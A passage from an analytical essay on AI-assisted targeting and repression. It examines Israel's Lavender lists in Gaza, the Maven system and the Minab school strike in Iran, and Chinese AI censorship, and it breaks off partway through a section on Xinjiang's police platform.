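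The army did not attack everyone on Lavender's list of potential targets, so 3,700 wrong names would not necessarily have led to 3,700 wrong strikes. Nobody outside the army knows how many people on the list it attacked, or whether the wrong names were more or less likely than the others to lead to a strike.

### The dispute over the reviews

The IDF rejects this account. In a 2024 reply to the Guardian, it called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and said it does not use AI that tries to predict whether someone is a terrorist. A longer statement by the IDF (2024), last updated on 19 October 2026, describes three human decisions. An analyst must independently examine the evidence for each target, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the analyst's finding, and an operational commander then decides whether to strike. According to the statement, an entry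 in Lavender can never be the only basis for calling someone a target.

The army's claim that no system predicts who is a militant is hard to believe. Unit 8200's data science chief said in the 2023 lecture that its software found "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants, and three people familiar with Lavender told The Washington Post that it scores each person on how likely they are to belong to a militant group. The rest of the army's reply is harder to assess because it mostly describes what the procedures require. Analysts under pressure in October 2023 may not have followed the rule to verify every target.

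The Washington Post's reporting partly supports both sides. Vetting a recommendation from Lavender or the Gospel could take from three minutes to five hours. Even the shortest review was nine times as long as B.'s 20 seconds. Before the war, analysts needed two pieces of intelligence from human sources to confirm a Lavender prediction. The army reduced this to one at the start of the war, which is still more than a check on the target's sex. But one soldier said that poorly trained troops in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without corroborating Lavender's prediction at all, and another person said that at times the only corroboration required was that the target was male.

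Israeli officers' approval practices most likely varied between units, from week to week and with the rank of the target. A separate investigation found the same male-only check that B. described, which supports B.'s account, but the evidence does not show that officers generally approved strikes after 20 seconds. B. was also describing only one stage of the process, and estimating civilian deaths took additional time.

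Longer reviews would not have required a very large staff. The Washington Post reports that about 300 soldiers worked around the clock in the army's "target factory" early in the war. The table shows how long 100 of them, working twelve-hour shifts, would have needed to review 37,000 names.

| Time per name | Total hours of work | Days for 100 reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 | less than 1 |
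| 3 minutes | 1,850 | 1.5 |
| 30 minutes | 18,500 | 15 |
| 5 hours | 185,000 | 154 |

Spending half an hour on each name would have taken about two weeks. The soldiers had other targets to vet, and a militant who wasn't bombed during that time could go on fighting. Still, army commanders could choose how much checking to do. One of Abraham's sources defended their choice, saying that an officer's time was worth spending on senior militant commanders, but that for junior militants the army was willing to accept the machine's margin of error and the resulting civilian deaths.

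This acceptance of error may matter more than the length of the reviews. "Mistakes were treated statistically," another source said. Once commanders had accepted a list with one wrong name in ten, an officer who was still unsure after an hour on a file had no clear reason to reject it. Several sources said they were in effect asked to treat Lavender's output as an order.

B. said that everyone in the unit had lost someone on 7 October, and trusted "a statistical mechanism" far more than a soldier whose friend had died two days earlier. A grieving officer may see a militant where there is none, but such an officer still chose the threshold and approved the strike. B. also said that the machine's coldness "made it easier".

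An analyst could click through to the information behind a prediction, but the senior commanders who made the final decision were not told whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or from human sources, according to The Washington Post. One former senior official doubted that even the person who prepared the report always knew. An internal audit had found that some of the army's language software misunderstood important Arabic slang. A commander who knew this could have asked for reports based on that software to be checked again, but only if the reports had identified the software.

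### Three causes of civilian deaths

Israeli strikes on suspected militants killed civilians because the army misidentified some targets, permitted a certain number of bystander deaths, and chose to attack people in their homes. Public debate about Lavender has focused on misidentification, although the other two causes may well have killed more people.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an army bombs 1,000 homes. The targeted man is a fighter in 900 of them and a civilian in the other 100. Each strike kills him and five relatives or neighbours, all civilians, so the strikes kill 5,100 civilians in total. A perfect identity check would save the 100 misidentified men and the 500 people killed with them, about 12% of the total. It wouldn't save the other 4,500, because they were killed alongside fighters whom the software had identified correctly.

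**Misidentification.** A careful approver could have prevented many of these deaths. Checking who was using a phone, or whether a man still belonged to Hamas, is ordinary intelligence work, though it takes time and a source other than Lavender. The Washington Post reports that the army used facial recognition to match people photographed in their homes with pictures in Lavender's database. One soldier said the matches seemed accurate, but that some soldiers worried nobody was confirming that those people were still active members.

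**Permitted civilian harm.** Two of Abraham's sources said that early in the war the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. Breaking the Silence, an Israeli organisation that collects soldiers' testimonies, also puts the figure at about 15, and the New York Times reported 20. The limit was far higher for senior commanders. One source said the army authorised about 300 civilian deaths to kill Ayman Nofal, who led Hamas's brigade in central Gaza.

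Sources describe a large increase in the number of civilian deaths the army would accept, but they disagree about its size. Mimran told The Washington Post that in 2014 the army accepted one civilian death for a high-level militant, while one of +972 Magazine's sources said that earlier operations had allowed dozens for a senior official. An American general who helped direct the air campaign against the Islamic State said that his forces usually allowed no civilian deaths for a low-level commander, and that he needed special permission for a strike expected to kill 15 civilians.

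After the first week, B. said, the army lowered the permitted number of civilian deaths from 15 to five, which made it "really difficult for us to attack" because the officers could not bomb a house when the whole family was home. Then the army raised the number again. B.'s account suggests that the lower limit by itself had protected whole families, since the officers and the software had stayed the same.

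The army replies that it assesses the military advantage and expected civilian harm of every strike individually, and that its rules do not let commanders approve strikes by category. If commanders made that assessment, a careful commander could have refused to kill 15 civilians to kill one foot soldier, and the law of proportionality would often have required a refusal. According to Abraham, a fixed limit on civilian deaths replaced the assessment. On both accounts, the analysts who confirmed identities had no say in how much civilian harm was acceptable.

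The number is also only as good as the estimate that officers compare with it. According to Abraham's sources, software took the number of people who had lived in a house before the war and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood's residents who seemed to have left. If half had left, the software assumed that a house where ten people had lived now held five. The Washington Post describes a similar tool that used mobile phones to estimate how many people remained in a district. A building showed green if its estimated occupancy was 25% or less, and a commander could then decide whether to bomb it. The tool did not count children without phones or adults whose batteries had run out.

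Such averages fail badly when people flee, because displaced families crowd together. One source recalled bombing a house without knowing that several families were hiding inside. In earlier wars the army had watched a house to see who was there, and one soldier said it might have telephoned the residents. An approver with an hour could have done either, but one who saw only the green light had no reason to suspect a problem. Human Rights Watch's *Gaza* (2024) warned that the army's digital tools, including one that estimates how many civilians are in an area before an attack, might be increasing the risk to civilians.

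**Strikes on homes.** "It's much easier to bomb a family's home," an officer called A. told Abraham. The surveillance system could link almost everyone in Gaza to a house, and the army used Where's Daddy? to detect when they were there. The sources said that in most cases there was no military activity in these houses. They agreed with the army that Hamas runs tunnels under hospitals and schools and places military equipment near civilians, which makes some civilian deaths hard to avoid. But an attack on a man asleep at home is different because the army chose to strike him there.

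Three sources said that the army used only unguided bombs on junior militants, to save the expensive guided ones, and that the unguided bombs usually destroyed the whole house. The army says that a clear majority of its munitions were precision-guided and that trained pilots can drop unguided ones accurately. However, accuracy would not have protected a family whose house was the target.

An approver could have prevented the bombing of homes the target had left by confirming, just before the strike, that he was still inside. But an approver who followed orders could do little to prevent strikes on homes where the target was present. The policy and the software both directed officers to houses, so more reliable confirmation made it more certain that a strike would hit a family. A commander could still refuse to strike a particular house, but an officer called C. said that when an attack did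 not go ahead, "you immediately move on to the next target", with another 36,000 waiting.

### How much of the killing was due to AI

By the truce of late November 2023, Israeli attacks had killed about 14,800 people, including about 6,000 children and 4,000 women, according to the Hamas-run government's media office. By 11 November, according to the United Nations, at least 312 families had each lost ten or more members, compared with 20 families in the whole 2014 war. Gaza's health ministry put the toll at 45,000 by December 2024. The Israeli army says the ministry's data are full of inconsistencies, but Abraham reports that the army has relied almost exclusively on the ministry's counts.

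The army's own estimates also imply that most of the dead were civilians. In late 2023 it thought it had killed between 1,000 and 3,000 militants, which would make roughly 80% to 93% of the 14,800 dead civilians. According to the Arab Reform Initiative's *Data, Decisions, and Death*, Israeli military data indicated that as of May 2025 five out of six Palestinians killed (about 83%) were civilians. These shares depend on how many of the dead fighters the army had identified. They also cover all causes of death, so they can't show what share of the dead were Lavender targets or people near them.

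The timing suggests that much of the killing did not depend on Lavender. By the time the army began adopting Lavender's lists automatically, about two weeks into the war, the dead already included 1,903 children, around 1,000 women and 187 elderly men. Half of the 2,687 targets bombed in the first five days were what the army calls "power targets", such as residential towers, banks and universities. Sources told +972 Magazine that the army destroys these mainly to shock the population into pressuring Hamas. +972 Magazine's *Bomb the area, gas the tunnels* reports that the army also bombed everything within tens or even hundreds of metres to kill commanders whose position in the tunnels it knew only roughly.

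Abraham's sources also disagree about how long Lavender mattered. An officer called E. said that the mass bombing of junior militants took place only in the first week or two, and that the army stopped it mainly to save bombs. If so, it ended at about the time others say the army approved the automatic use of the lists. Another source said that a few weeks into the war, when Israeli brigades entered Gaza, the army expanded its targets to everyone Lavender had marked. These accounts cannot all be right, and the number of deaths connected with Lavender could be several times larger under one than under another.

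The best evidence that AI increased the destruction is that the army used to run out of targets. Sources told +972 Magazine that the air force, hitting 100 to 200 targets a day, had nothing of military value left to bomb after three weeks in 2014 and ten days in 2021. In 2023 the target bank ran low again, but according to two people familiar with the operation, the Gospel refilled it quickly enough for the bombing to continue without a break. *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (Brumfiel, 2023) reported that Israeli forces had struck more than 22,000 targets by mid-December. But the army had also widened its definition of a target to include every junior member of Hamas, so even analysts working by hand would have found more to bomb, though more slowly.

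Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, describes how target-finding software can make a war more destructive without anyone breaking the law. The law of war permits attacks on enemy fighters but never requires them. Armies have always left many lawful targets alone, partly because they lacked the staff to find them all. If software finds them, that limit disappears, and an army that hates its enemy may attack every lawful target. An approver who checks only whether each strike is lawful would approve them all.

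Shereshevsky is more sceptical of the common view that officers simply defer to machines. An experiment by Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross found no automation bias. Participants were less willing to approve a strike when the information came from a decision-support system than from human intelligence officers, especially if many civilians were likely to die. More detailed information removed the difference. But the participants did not face the pressure Abraham's sources describe from superiors who wanted more targets and had told officers to accept the list.

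The army says its tools reduced civilian harm and made human work more accurate. That may be true of a particular strike, if the alternative was an officer guessing from older information, but total civilian harm could still have risen because the army carried out so many more strikes. David Omand, a former head of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, cautioned against attributing too much to the software, telling The National (2024), "If things are going wrong, it's because human beings have the wrong rules." The shifting limits on civilian deaths support Omand's view, but the rule that allowed attacks on every junior member would have been much harder to apply without software to find them.

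Shereshevsky considers it an open question whether Israel would have destroyed much less without these systems or would have bombed as widely as its analysts could manage. Answering it would require the army's records of each strike: the target's score, the threshold that day, the time the reviewer took, the estimate of civilian deaths, and who actually died. The army may have no record of who died in strikes on suspected junior militants. In earlier wars, after a strike on an individual, it listened to relatives' phone calls to find out whom it had killed. Abraham's sources say that, to save time, it dropped this check for people marked by Lavender.

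## Iran: the strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The American military had for years classified the site as a facility of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, and it kept that classification after the site became a school. Finding the building therefore did not require a score like the ones Lavender used to list people in Gaza.

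The Pentagon has not published its inquiry into the strike. Most public information about the causes comes from a September 2026 Bloomberg investigation, for which more than two dozen current and former officials spoke anonymously. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* summarises it at length, though the officials put less blame on AI than the headline suggests. Outsiders cannot check what the officials left out, and some officials may have wanted to shift blame to another office or to a contractor. Their account of the building is easier to check because commercial satellite images show how it changed.

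### The Maven Smart System

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017. According to Democracy Now!, Google was an early partner but withdrew after more than 3,000 of its workers signed a letter opposing the work, and Palantir took over. Palantir's Maven Smart System combines more than 150 data inputs into one picture for commanders. Staff can plan a strike in it by clicking, dragging and dropping, which cuts hours or days of work to minutes, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*.

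A target can begin as a detection, when software marks something in an image that looks like a launcher and a person confirms it, or as an entry that an analyst wrote in an intelligence database years earlier. In either case, the system then helps staff decide how urgent the target is and which weapon to use, and a commander approves the strike. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven for both tasks in Iran.

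A target used to pass through a long line of intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting officers, lawyers and commanders. Officials told Bloomberg that Maven now dominates the process, from the first intelligence inputs to the later reviews. Several reviewers may therefore see the same evidence.

Maven's accuracy, which its critics often cite, has little to do with Minab. Air Force Times gives Pentagon figures, first published in 2024, that Maven correctly identified about 60% of objects, and less than 30% in bad weather or poor visibility, compared with 84% for human analysts. These figures measure how well the software recognises objects in images. The school was a large building that had not moved, and the military was wrong about what people used it for.

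American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Airwars, a British group that monitors air strikes, found that the first days of the war involved far more targets than any recent American or Israeli campaign, according to The Intercept (2026).

### Claude in the Iran war

Anthropic's Claude ran inside Maven at the time. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. But heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* concludes that, contrary to early reports, a chatbot such as Claude apparently did not play a decisive role in choosing targets. Both could be true if "suggested" means that Claude sorted or summarised sites already in the military's databases. Nobody has shown publicly what, if anything, Claude did with the Minab entry.

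The missiles hit the school less than eleven hours after President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, but the Pentagon had six months to comply. Anthropic's red lines would not have prevented this use either, because officers approved the strike.

In March more than 120 House Democrats wrote to Hegseth asking what part AI, including Maven, had played in identifying the school as a target. The Pentagon refused to answer publicly, citing the investigation. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Hegseth's office had already referred journalists with the same question to Central Command, which runs American operations in the region and also declined to comment.

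Hegseth assured the Senate that "humans make decisions," and this appears to be true of Minab. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, has also said that humans decide. Chennamkulath (2026) points out in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* that none of the reporting shows AI choosing the school by itself.

### How the school stayed on the target list

The school stood on land that had belonged to a naval unit of the Revolutionary Guard. It was still inside the same outer wall as a Guard base, according to an Associated Press assessment in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), but a fence had separated the two for more than a decade. By 2017 the school also had its own walls and entrances. A satellite image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. Some pupils were the children of Guard officers, and others came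 from the town, where most people belong to the Baluch minority.

American intelligence analysts noticed the changes, and in 2019 one of them recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. Nobody updated the main database, which still listed the site as a Guard facility when planners began looking for targets that would paralyse Iran's military before it could respond. Sites linked to the Guard's navy were high on their list. Staff entered the Minab site into Maven with the other candidates, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day.

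Human Rights Watch (2026) cites a New York Times report that Central Command officers created the target coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service. In June the Times reported that the officials who prepared the target had used seven-year-old satellite images that did not show the school.

That detail is puzzling because the walls, the pitch and the painted playground were already there by early 2019, seven years before the strike. The imagery may have been older than reported or not sharp enough, or nobody may have recognised the building as a school. In the last case, someone could have caught the error by looking more closely at a picture the military already had.

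The missiles struck at around 10:45 a.m., about an hour after the bombing of Iran began, when hundreds of pupils were probably in the building. There is still no final count of the dead. Iranian state media reported 168 dead, most of them children, in one story and 168 children and 14 adults dead in another. Iranian authorities told the New York Times that at least 175 people had died. Even by Bloomberg's lower figure, no American targeting error this century has killed more children.

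### Would a more careful approver have stopped it?

An approver who read the file slowly and thoroughly would probably still have approved the strike. The database entry, the coordinates and the imagery all indicated a Guard base, which looked like confirmation, but all three were out of date in the same way. Semafor similarly argues that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared old satellite photographs with current ones.

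The file may have contained one warning, the age of the imagery. An approver who saw that the newest picture was seven years old could have withheld approval until someone supplied a recent one. No published account shows whether the date was on the approver's screen. The approver would also have needed the habit of checking the age of each piece of evidence, and a commander who accepted the delay.

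The military employs specialists who closely compare satellite images to find changes. According to Semafor, it is unclear whether anyone asked for such a comparison at Minab. If it takes roughly half an hour to find a recent commercial image of a site and compare it with the old one, 50 analysts could check 1,000 targets in about ten hours. A large base may take longer, but analysts could have begun with the sites whose imagery was oldest.

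Officials told Bloomberg that there was little time because the administration urgently wanted an overwhelming attack. Commanders often have to hurry when troops are under fire, but Laurie Blank, a former special counsel in the Pentagon's legal office, said that a rush to hit pre-planned targets "just isn't the same thing", especially when a country starts the operation by choice. The school building could not move, so the planners could have left out any site that nobody had checked recently and attacked it later in the war. But they wanted to strike before Iran could respond, and Iran could have used the delay to disperse boats and missiles from any postponed site that was a real base.

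An analyst doing ordinary work discovered the error and noted it in 2019, seven years before anyone had to approve a strike. If the two systems had been connected, or if someone had been responsible for copying such notes into the main database, the site would probably never have reached Maven as a military target. A connection alone might not have been enough, since a remark about new walls does not necessarily change a site's classification, but a planner who read the remark would have had a reason to order a new picture.

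Some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, officials told Bloomberg, and investigators don't know why they expected this. Someone with that belief would take the absence of a warning as evidence that the data were sound. This is a form of automation bias, although Maven itself had given no wrong advice about the school's history. These staff had misunderstood what the software did, much like the Patriot officer in 2003.

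Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the quality of the data or for spotting gaps in the intelligence, and that no evidence showed its software to be at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government was mainly responsible for the quality of the data, but said that users often come to understand such tools differently from what the contract provides. Palantir's reply is partly reasonable, because a program that ranks targets correctly from a false record has not malfunctioned. But if the officials are right, Palantir thought the military was checking the data, while some people in the military thought Maven was checking it. A company that sells a system for planning strikes in minutes can foresee that its users will check less, and could display the age of each record prominently.

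After deadly strikes in Iraq and Afghanistan, Congress passed a law in 2019 telling the Pentagon to reduce civilian casualties, and the Biden administration then set up specialist civilian-harm teams. The teams helped commanders confirm that targets were military and draw up "no-strike" lists of places such as schools and religious sites, according to Michigan Public (2026). They also reported where many civilians were present and suggested smaller or more precise weapons.

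Hegseth cut the teams by about 90%, to fewer than 20 people across the department. Central Command's team went from ten people to one. No specialist on civilian harm reviewed the Minab site before the strike, and the rules did not require it. At a press conference on 2 March, Hegseth praised the precision of the air campaign and promised "no stupid rules of engagement".

It is uncertain whether the old team would have saved the school. Ten people would have had to review 1,000 targets, or 100 each, and because the review was optional, planners in a hurry might have skipped it. Still, this was the only group whose job was to ask what civilians were doing at a site. It would have started from maps, local information and lists of schools, which the targeting file lacked. Semafor reports that a fair amount of public information showed a school at the base. One specialist could not have searched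 for it at every site, but ten could at least have checked the targets in towns.

Even if commanders had still wanted to hit the base around the school, knowing about the school would have let them take precautions. They could have struck the rest of the compound at night, when the classrooms would have been empty, and aimed well away from the school. An approver who believed the whole compound was military had no reason to consider when classes were held.

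### The unreleased inquiry

The American military normally assesses a strike in three stages. The first two determine, among other things, whether the weapon hit and damaged its target. *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (Cohen, 2026), a CNN report based on anonymous sources, states that staff finished these two stages within a week and concluded that the United States was responsible. In the third stage, analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, examine all the relevant imagery and intelligence. By early July nobody had ordered the third stage for Minab, although Cohen's sources said that it almost always follows a notable strike straight away.

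The Pentagon announced a separate investigation in March. Its investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike and gave their findings to Central Command in April. One of Cohen's sources said the command had "locked down" the results, so only a handful of officers could read them. An American official gave a different explanation, saying that the investigation was meant to replace the third stage and took longer because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes.

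Secrecy made further mistakes harder to prevent. Cohen's sources said the interviews contained information that could have helped commanders avoid similar ones while they were still launching strikes on Iran. If seven-year-old imagery led to one wrong target, other entries in the same database probably relied on outdated imagery too, and officers who could not read the findings did not know which kinds to distrust.

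Lawmakers demanded the findings of the Pentagon's inquiry on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Trump, who had at first blamed Iran, told Fox News the next day, "I don't think anybody's going to ever be able to say what happened there." By September, officials familiar with the inquiry said it had been effectively complete for several months, but a Pentagon spokesperson said it was still under way. Cooper had promised Congress transparency in May, but there was no sign by early December that the Pentagon had released the report.

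### The UN mission's finding

The United Nations Human Rights Council set up a fact-finding mission on Iran in 2022. On 17 September 2026 the mission reported "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed a war crime at Minab by launching an indiscriminate attack. It reached the same conclusion about a strike on a sports hall in Lamerd on the same day as the Minab attack. The Lamerd strike killed 22 people, and the United States denies carrying it out. The mission also accused Iran's government of crimes against humanity for killing protesters. Its report is not legally binding, but courts might eventually use its evidence.

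The mission concluded that the missiles were aimed at the school building and had not strayed from a strike on the neighbouring base. Some headlines about its report stated that the United States had intentionally targeted the school, but the mission did not conclude that anyone had set out to kill schoolchildren. According to the passages quoted by Anzalone (2026) in *UN Report*, for the campaigning site Antiwar.com, the most likely explanation was a series of failures to verify the target, including reliance on outdated intelligence. The mission nevertheless called the failure "beyond mere negligence" and attributed "recklessness" to the United States.

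Recklessness requires more than a mistake. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* quotes the report as saying that American forces hit the school "while being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object". That description is hard to apply to an approver who saw a file describing a naval base. The 2019 analyst knew the site had changed but, as far as anyone has reported, had no part in the strike.

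The charge fits the people who planned the opening attack better. Anyone who orders strikes on more than 1,000 sites from old records can expect some of the records to be wrong, without knowing which. Planners who knew this and skipped a quick check of recent images accepted a risk to whoever lived or studied at the wrongly listed sites. A defender of the planners could answer that every large air campaign carries a known risk of error, so knowing of the risk cannot by itself make a campaign criminal. This defense is weaker when the check takes little effort and the attacker chooses the date. The mission found that the school was clearly identifiable as civilian and that the United States had failed to do "everything feasible" to verify it.

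The Straits Times carried a Reuters report with a claim missing from most other accounts. According to the mission, American forces relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, and did not adequately verify it. If so, the file contained newer information than the database entry, and an approver could have asked who had seen the commander, when, and in which building. Those questions might have revealed the school. Officials describing the Pentagon inquiry instead present the site as a fixed facility that was on the target list because of its old classification.

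The White House did not address the evidence. Its spokesperson, Anna Kelly, said the Human Rights Council had been "spouting unserious nonsense for decades" and that only Iran's government had committed war crimes in the conflict. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the State Department said it gave the findings no credibility and that the United States had withdrawn from the council over what it called anti-American rhetoric and antisemitism. In June Trump had said "nobody" attacked the school on purpose, but the mission's finding of recklessness does not depend on anyone having targeted the school deliberately.

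### Palantir's checking tool

After the strike, Palantir added a function to its software that rechecks the intelligence behind a proposed target. A source told Bloomberg that the function looks for "factors that would disqualify a target" and flags inconsistencies and inaccuracies that human reviewers may have missed, Hindustan Times reports. Some Central Command staff had wrongly believed that Maven was already doing roughly this.

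It could examine 1,000 files in the time available and check the last as thoroughly as the first, which no approver could do alone. If the reports about the imagery are right, a simple rule that flagged any target without an image from the past year would have caught the Minab entry. A search of public maps and websites for schools near each set of coordinates might also have caught it.

Whether the tool would have caught the error depends on which records it can search. If it searches only those already in Maven, it would have found a database entry, coordinates and an old image that all agreed. It would not have found the analyst's 2019 note, which was in the other system. The published descriptions don't specify which sources the tool uses, or how often it misses a bad target or rejects a good one.

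The new function could also make human reviewers less careful. Before February, some of them trusted Maven to find stale intelligence even though it couldn't, and they now have a much better reason to trust it. Commanders also have to decide what to do when the tool flags a target. If Maven had marked the Minab site as doubtful in the last days of February, somebody would still have had to remove it from the first day's list or find a current photograph while the administration was pressing for the attack to begin.

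## Censorship and political policing

An approver who learned that the building in Minab was a school would have had a reason to stop the strike, since nobody is known to have wanted to hit one. By contrast, a censor who reads a post carefully and recognises it as criticism of the government has found what the government wants to remove. The harm in censorship comes mostly from the rules, and the censor's job is to apply them.

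China is the best-documented case. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, found that AI now does much of the online censorship there, but that companies still hire people to make the political judgements. Its evidence includes procurement documents, company filings and more than 100 job advertisements for censors. Some of the evidence is companies' descriptions of their own products, and a firm that sells censorship software has a reason to exaggerate how well it works.

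### How a post disappears

The Communist Party decides which subjects are off limits. The laws use broad terms, forbidding content that "subverts state power" or "harms the national image". Officials add detail as events unfold, so a censor's instructions can change from day to day.

Social media companies turn these instructions into manuals with examples. *Leaked files reveal China is using AI to erase history of Tiananmen Square massacre* (Xiao, 2025) describes more than 230 pages of such material, which industry insiders gave to the Australian broadcaster ABC. A 2022 manual for censors at Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, classes the famous photograph of a man facing a column of tanks as a "subversive picture". According to the manual, an algorithm could instantly flag even "one banana and four apples in a line".

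The ABC understands that censors use such examples to train AI tools. Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025) describes a leaked dataset that seems to serve the same purpose. It contains 133,000 pieces of content and prompts for a language model to classify them and rank their sensitivity. The 38 categories range from sport and culture to political controversies. Nobody has established where the dataset came from, so it is better evidence of how to build a censorship model than of who is using one.

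Once trained, the software scans every post. A system sold by Baidu, China's best-known search company, estimates the probability that a post breaks a rule, then blocks it, slows its spread or queues it for review, depending on thresholds that people set. Censorship also covers private messages. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) gives an example from September 2025, when a microphone caught President Xi Jinping talking about people living to 150. A WeChat user sent a colleague a joke about it. The message appeared on the sender's computer, vanished from the sender's phone and never reached the colleague.

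Human censors handle the unclear cases, such as satire and coded language. A video that spreads quickly or resembles banned material may go through four levels of human checks. But one internal memo summed up the approach as "Delete first. Review later." Some censors have to review hundreds of posts an hour. At 300 an hour, they would have 12 seconds for each, less than the 20 seconds per name that one Israeli officer described. Software records their speed and accuracy, and they can lose their jobs for mistakes.

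If a post breaks the rules, the platform can delete it or hide it from almost everyone except its author, who may never notice. Tencent, which owns WeChat, gives users risk scores and punishes repeat offenders more severely. Users have no formal way to appeal. Some cases also reach the police. Baidu reports cooperating with them in more than 100 criminal cases. Its tools for this focus on fraud and cybercrime, but a platform could report a political post in the same way.

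### Chinese content law

Chinese law leaves most online censorship to companies. Online platforms must police their users, and the authorities can suspend or close those that don't. Since March 2022, companies that recommend content by algorithm have had to "actively spread positive energy", which usually means promoting praise of party policies and national achievements. Rules issued in 2023 require generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values".

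A national standard from 2025 requires developers of generative AI to discard any source of training data if more than 5% of it is "illegal or undesirable". They must then test the model with questions from 31 categories of risk. The model has to refuse at least 95% of the questions on forbidden topics and no more than 5% of those on permitted ones.

Test questions published with the standard show how much is forbidden. "How to plan a peaceful demonstration?" counts as a violation of socialist values. So does "How can citizens criticise government policy without breaking the law?", even though the person asking wants to obey the law.

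Unlike American policy on autonomous weapons, the standard limits errors in both directions. The cap on unnecessary refusals helps users with harmless questions, but it probably also makes the censorship easier to tolerate, since most people rarely encounter it.

These duties have created a market. Large companies sell moderation software to smaller ones, and the German Marshall Fund's *Outsourcing Influence* (2026) describes for-profit firms as "structurally embedded" in Chinese censorship, surveillance and propaganda. More than 3,000 staffing companies recruited or supplied censors in 2025, according to research that Ryan and colleagues cite. Most of the jobs they found were for graduates or beginners and typically paid 3,000 to 6,000 yuan a month (about $420 to $840). So the person who makes the final decision on a post is often a badly paid newcomer whose employer fears the regulator.

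All of this is lawful in China. An AI supplier that had agreed there to an any-lawful-use clause would have no grounds to object.

### Chatbots that censor themselves

People train a chatbot to avoid forbidden subjects by choosing its training data and rating its practice answers. When the chatbot later refuses to discuss one of those subjects, no human censor approves the refusal. Chinese engineers told the news outlet Initium Media that the training work was like a game of "Whac-a-Mole", because trainers must keep anticipating euphemisms that keyword filters would miss.

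Ryan and colleagues asked four Chinese models and two American ones to describe 200 images, most of them politically sensitive. The Chinese models more often refused to answer or left out the sensitive details. Some Chinese models still refused when the researchers accessed them through American providers, which suggests that the developers had built the censorship into the models. Alibaba's Qwen showed the strongest signs of this. OpenAI's ChatGPT also moderated its answers, while Google's Gemini was the most open.

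Developers can tighten this censorship with an update. Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a research group, found that an early 2025 version of the Chinese model DeepSeek described China's territorial disputes in the South China Sea in some detail. Answers from a version released a few months later were less informative and supported the official position more firmly. Users may not realise that a bland answer leaves anything out, whereas the author of a deleted post may notice and complain.

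### What a careful censor achieves

Suppose, with invented numbers, that software flags 10,000 posts in a day, of which 6,000 criticise the government and 4,000 are harmless photographs of fruit. Reviewers who approve every flag delete all 10,000. Reviewers who make no mistakes delete only the 6,000 critical posts, which raises precision from 60% to 100%. This helps the people who posted the photographs, but the government's critics still lose all 6,000 of their posts.

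Someone approving a target list can only remove names, but censors can also add to the posts that the software catches. The job advertisements ask them to help improve the software, which in practice means reporting what it missed or wrongly flagged and explaining new slang to the engineers. Baidu feeds reviewers' decisions back into its models. A conscientious censor might restore a wrongly flagged picture of fruit and also explain a new pun about Xi. Both corrections make the software more accurate, but the second will also lead it to block posts by people the censor never hears of.

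The state needs this help because people who fear punishment censor themselves or write in code, which leaves developers with few openly critical posts to train software on. Scholars call this the "authoritarian data problem". Law explains that posts from foreign platforms only partly fill the gap, because people in China discuss politics in a different style. Reviewers who know the latest jokes make up for the missing data.

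### Xinjiang's police platform

Police in Xinjiang, in north-west China, use software to pick out people instead of posts. The region is home to about 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. Officials there have used a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform since late 2016. For Human Rights Watch's *China’s Algorithms of Repression*, a German security company reverse-engineered a copy of the phone app that officers use to communicate with the system. The researchers could not log in, so they learned what officers collect and investigate but did not see the central system working.

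The platform gathers data on everyone in the region. It tracks phones, identity cards and vehicles, and monitors electricity use and visits to petrol stations. Officials enter further details by hand, such as the colour of a person's car and their exact height. The Irish Times' *China Cables* also reports the use of questionnaires that officials fill in at people's homes and facial recognition from street cameras.

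The platform flags people who depart from what it treats as normal, for example by using a phone registered to another person, consuming more electricity than usual or leaving their home district without permission. Officers also look out for people who avoid the front door or don't socialise with their neighbours, and for anyone who uses one of 51 network tools, including WhatsApp. A relative's new phone number can be enough to prompt an investigation. Many of these rules are simple and require no sophisticated AI.

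An officer then receives a task in the app, questions the person, may search their phone and reports back. Other officials decide whether to detain people on the resulting lists. Every arrest has a human in the loop, but supervisors also use the app to watch the officers, and it scores them on how well they complete their tasks.

### One week in June 2017

A leaked police bulletin shows what people did with the platform's flags in one week. It covers four prefectures in southern Xinjiang from 19 to 25 June 2017, and an English translation appears in Inkyfada's *“Integrated Joint Operation Platform” Daily Essentials Bulletin* (2019). The platform sent local authorities the names of 24,412 "suspicious persons". This is what had happened to them by the end of the week:

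| Outcome | People | Share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to "education and training" | 15,683 | 64.2% |
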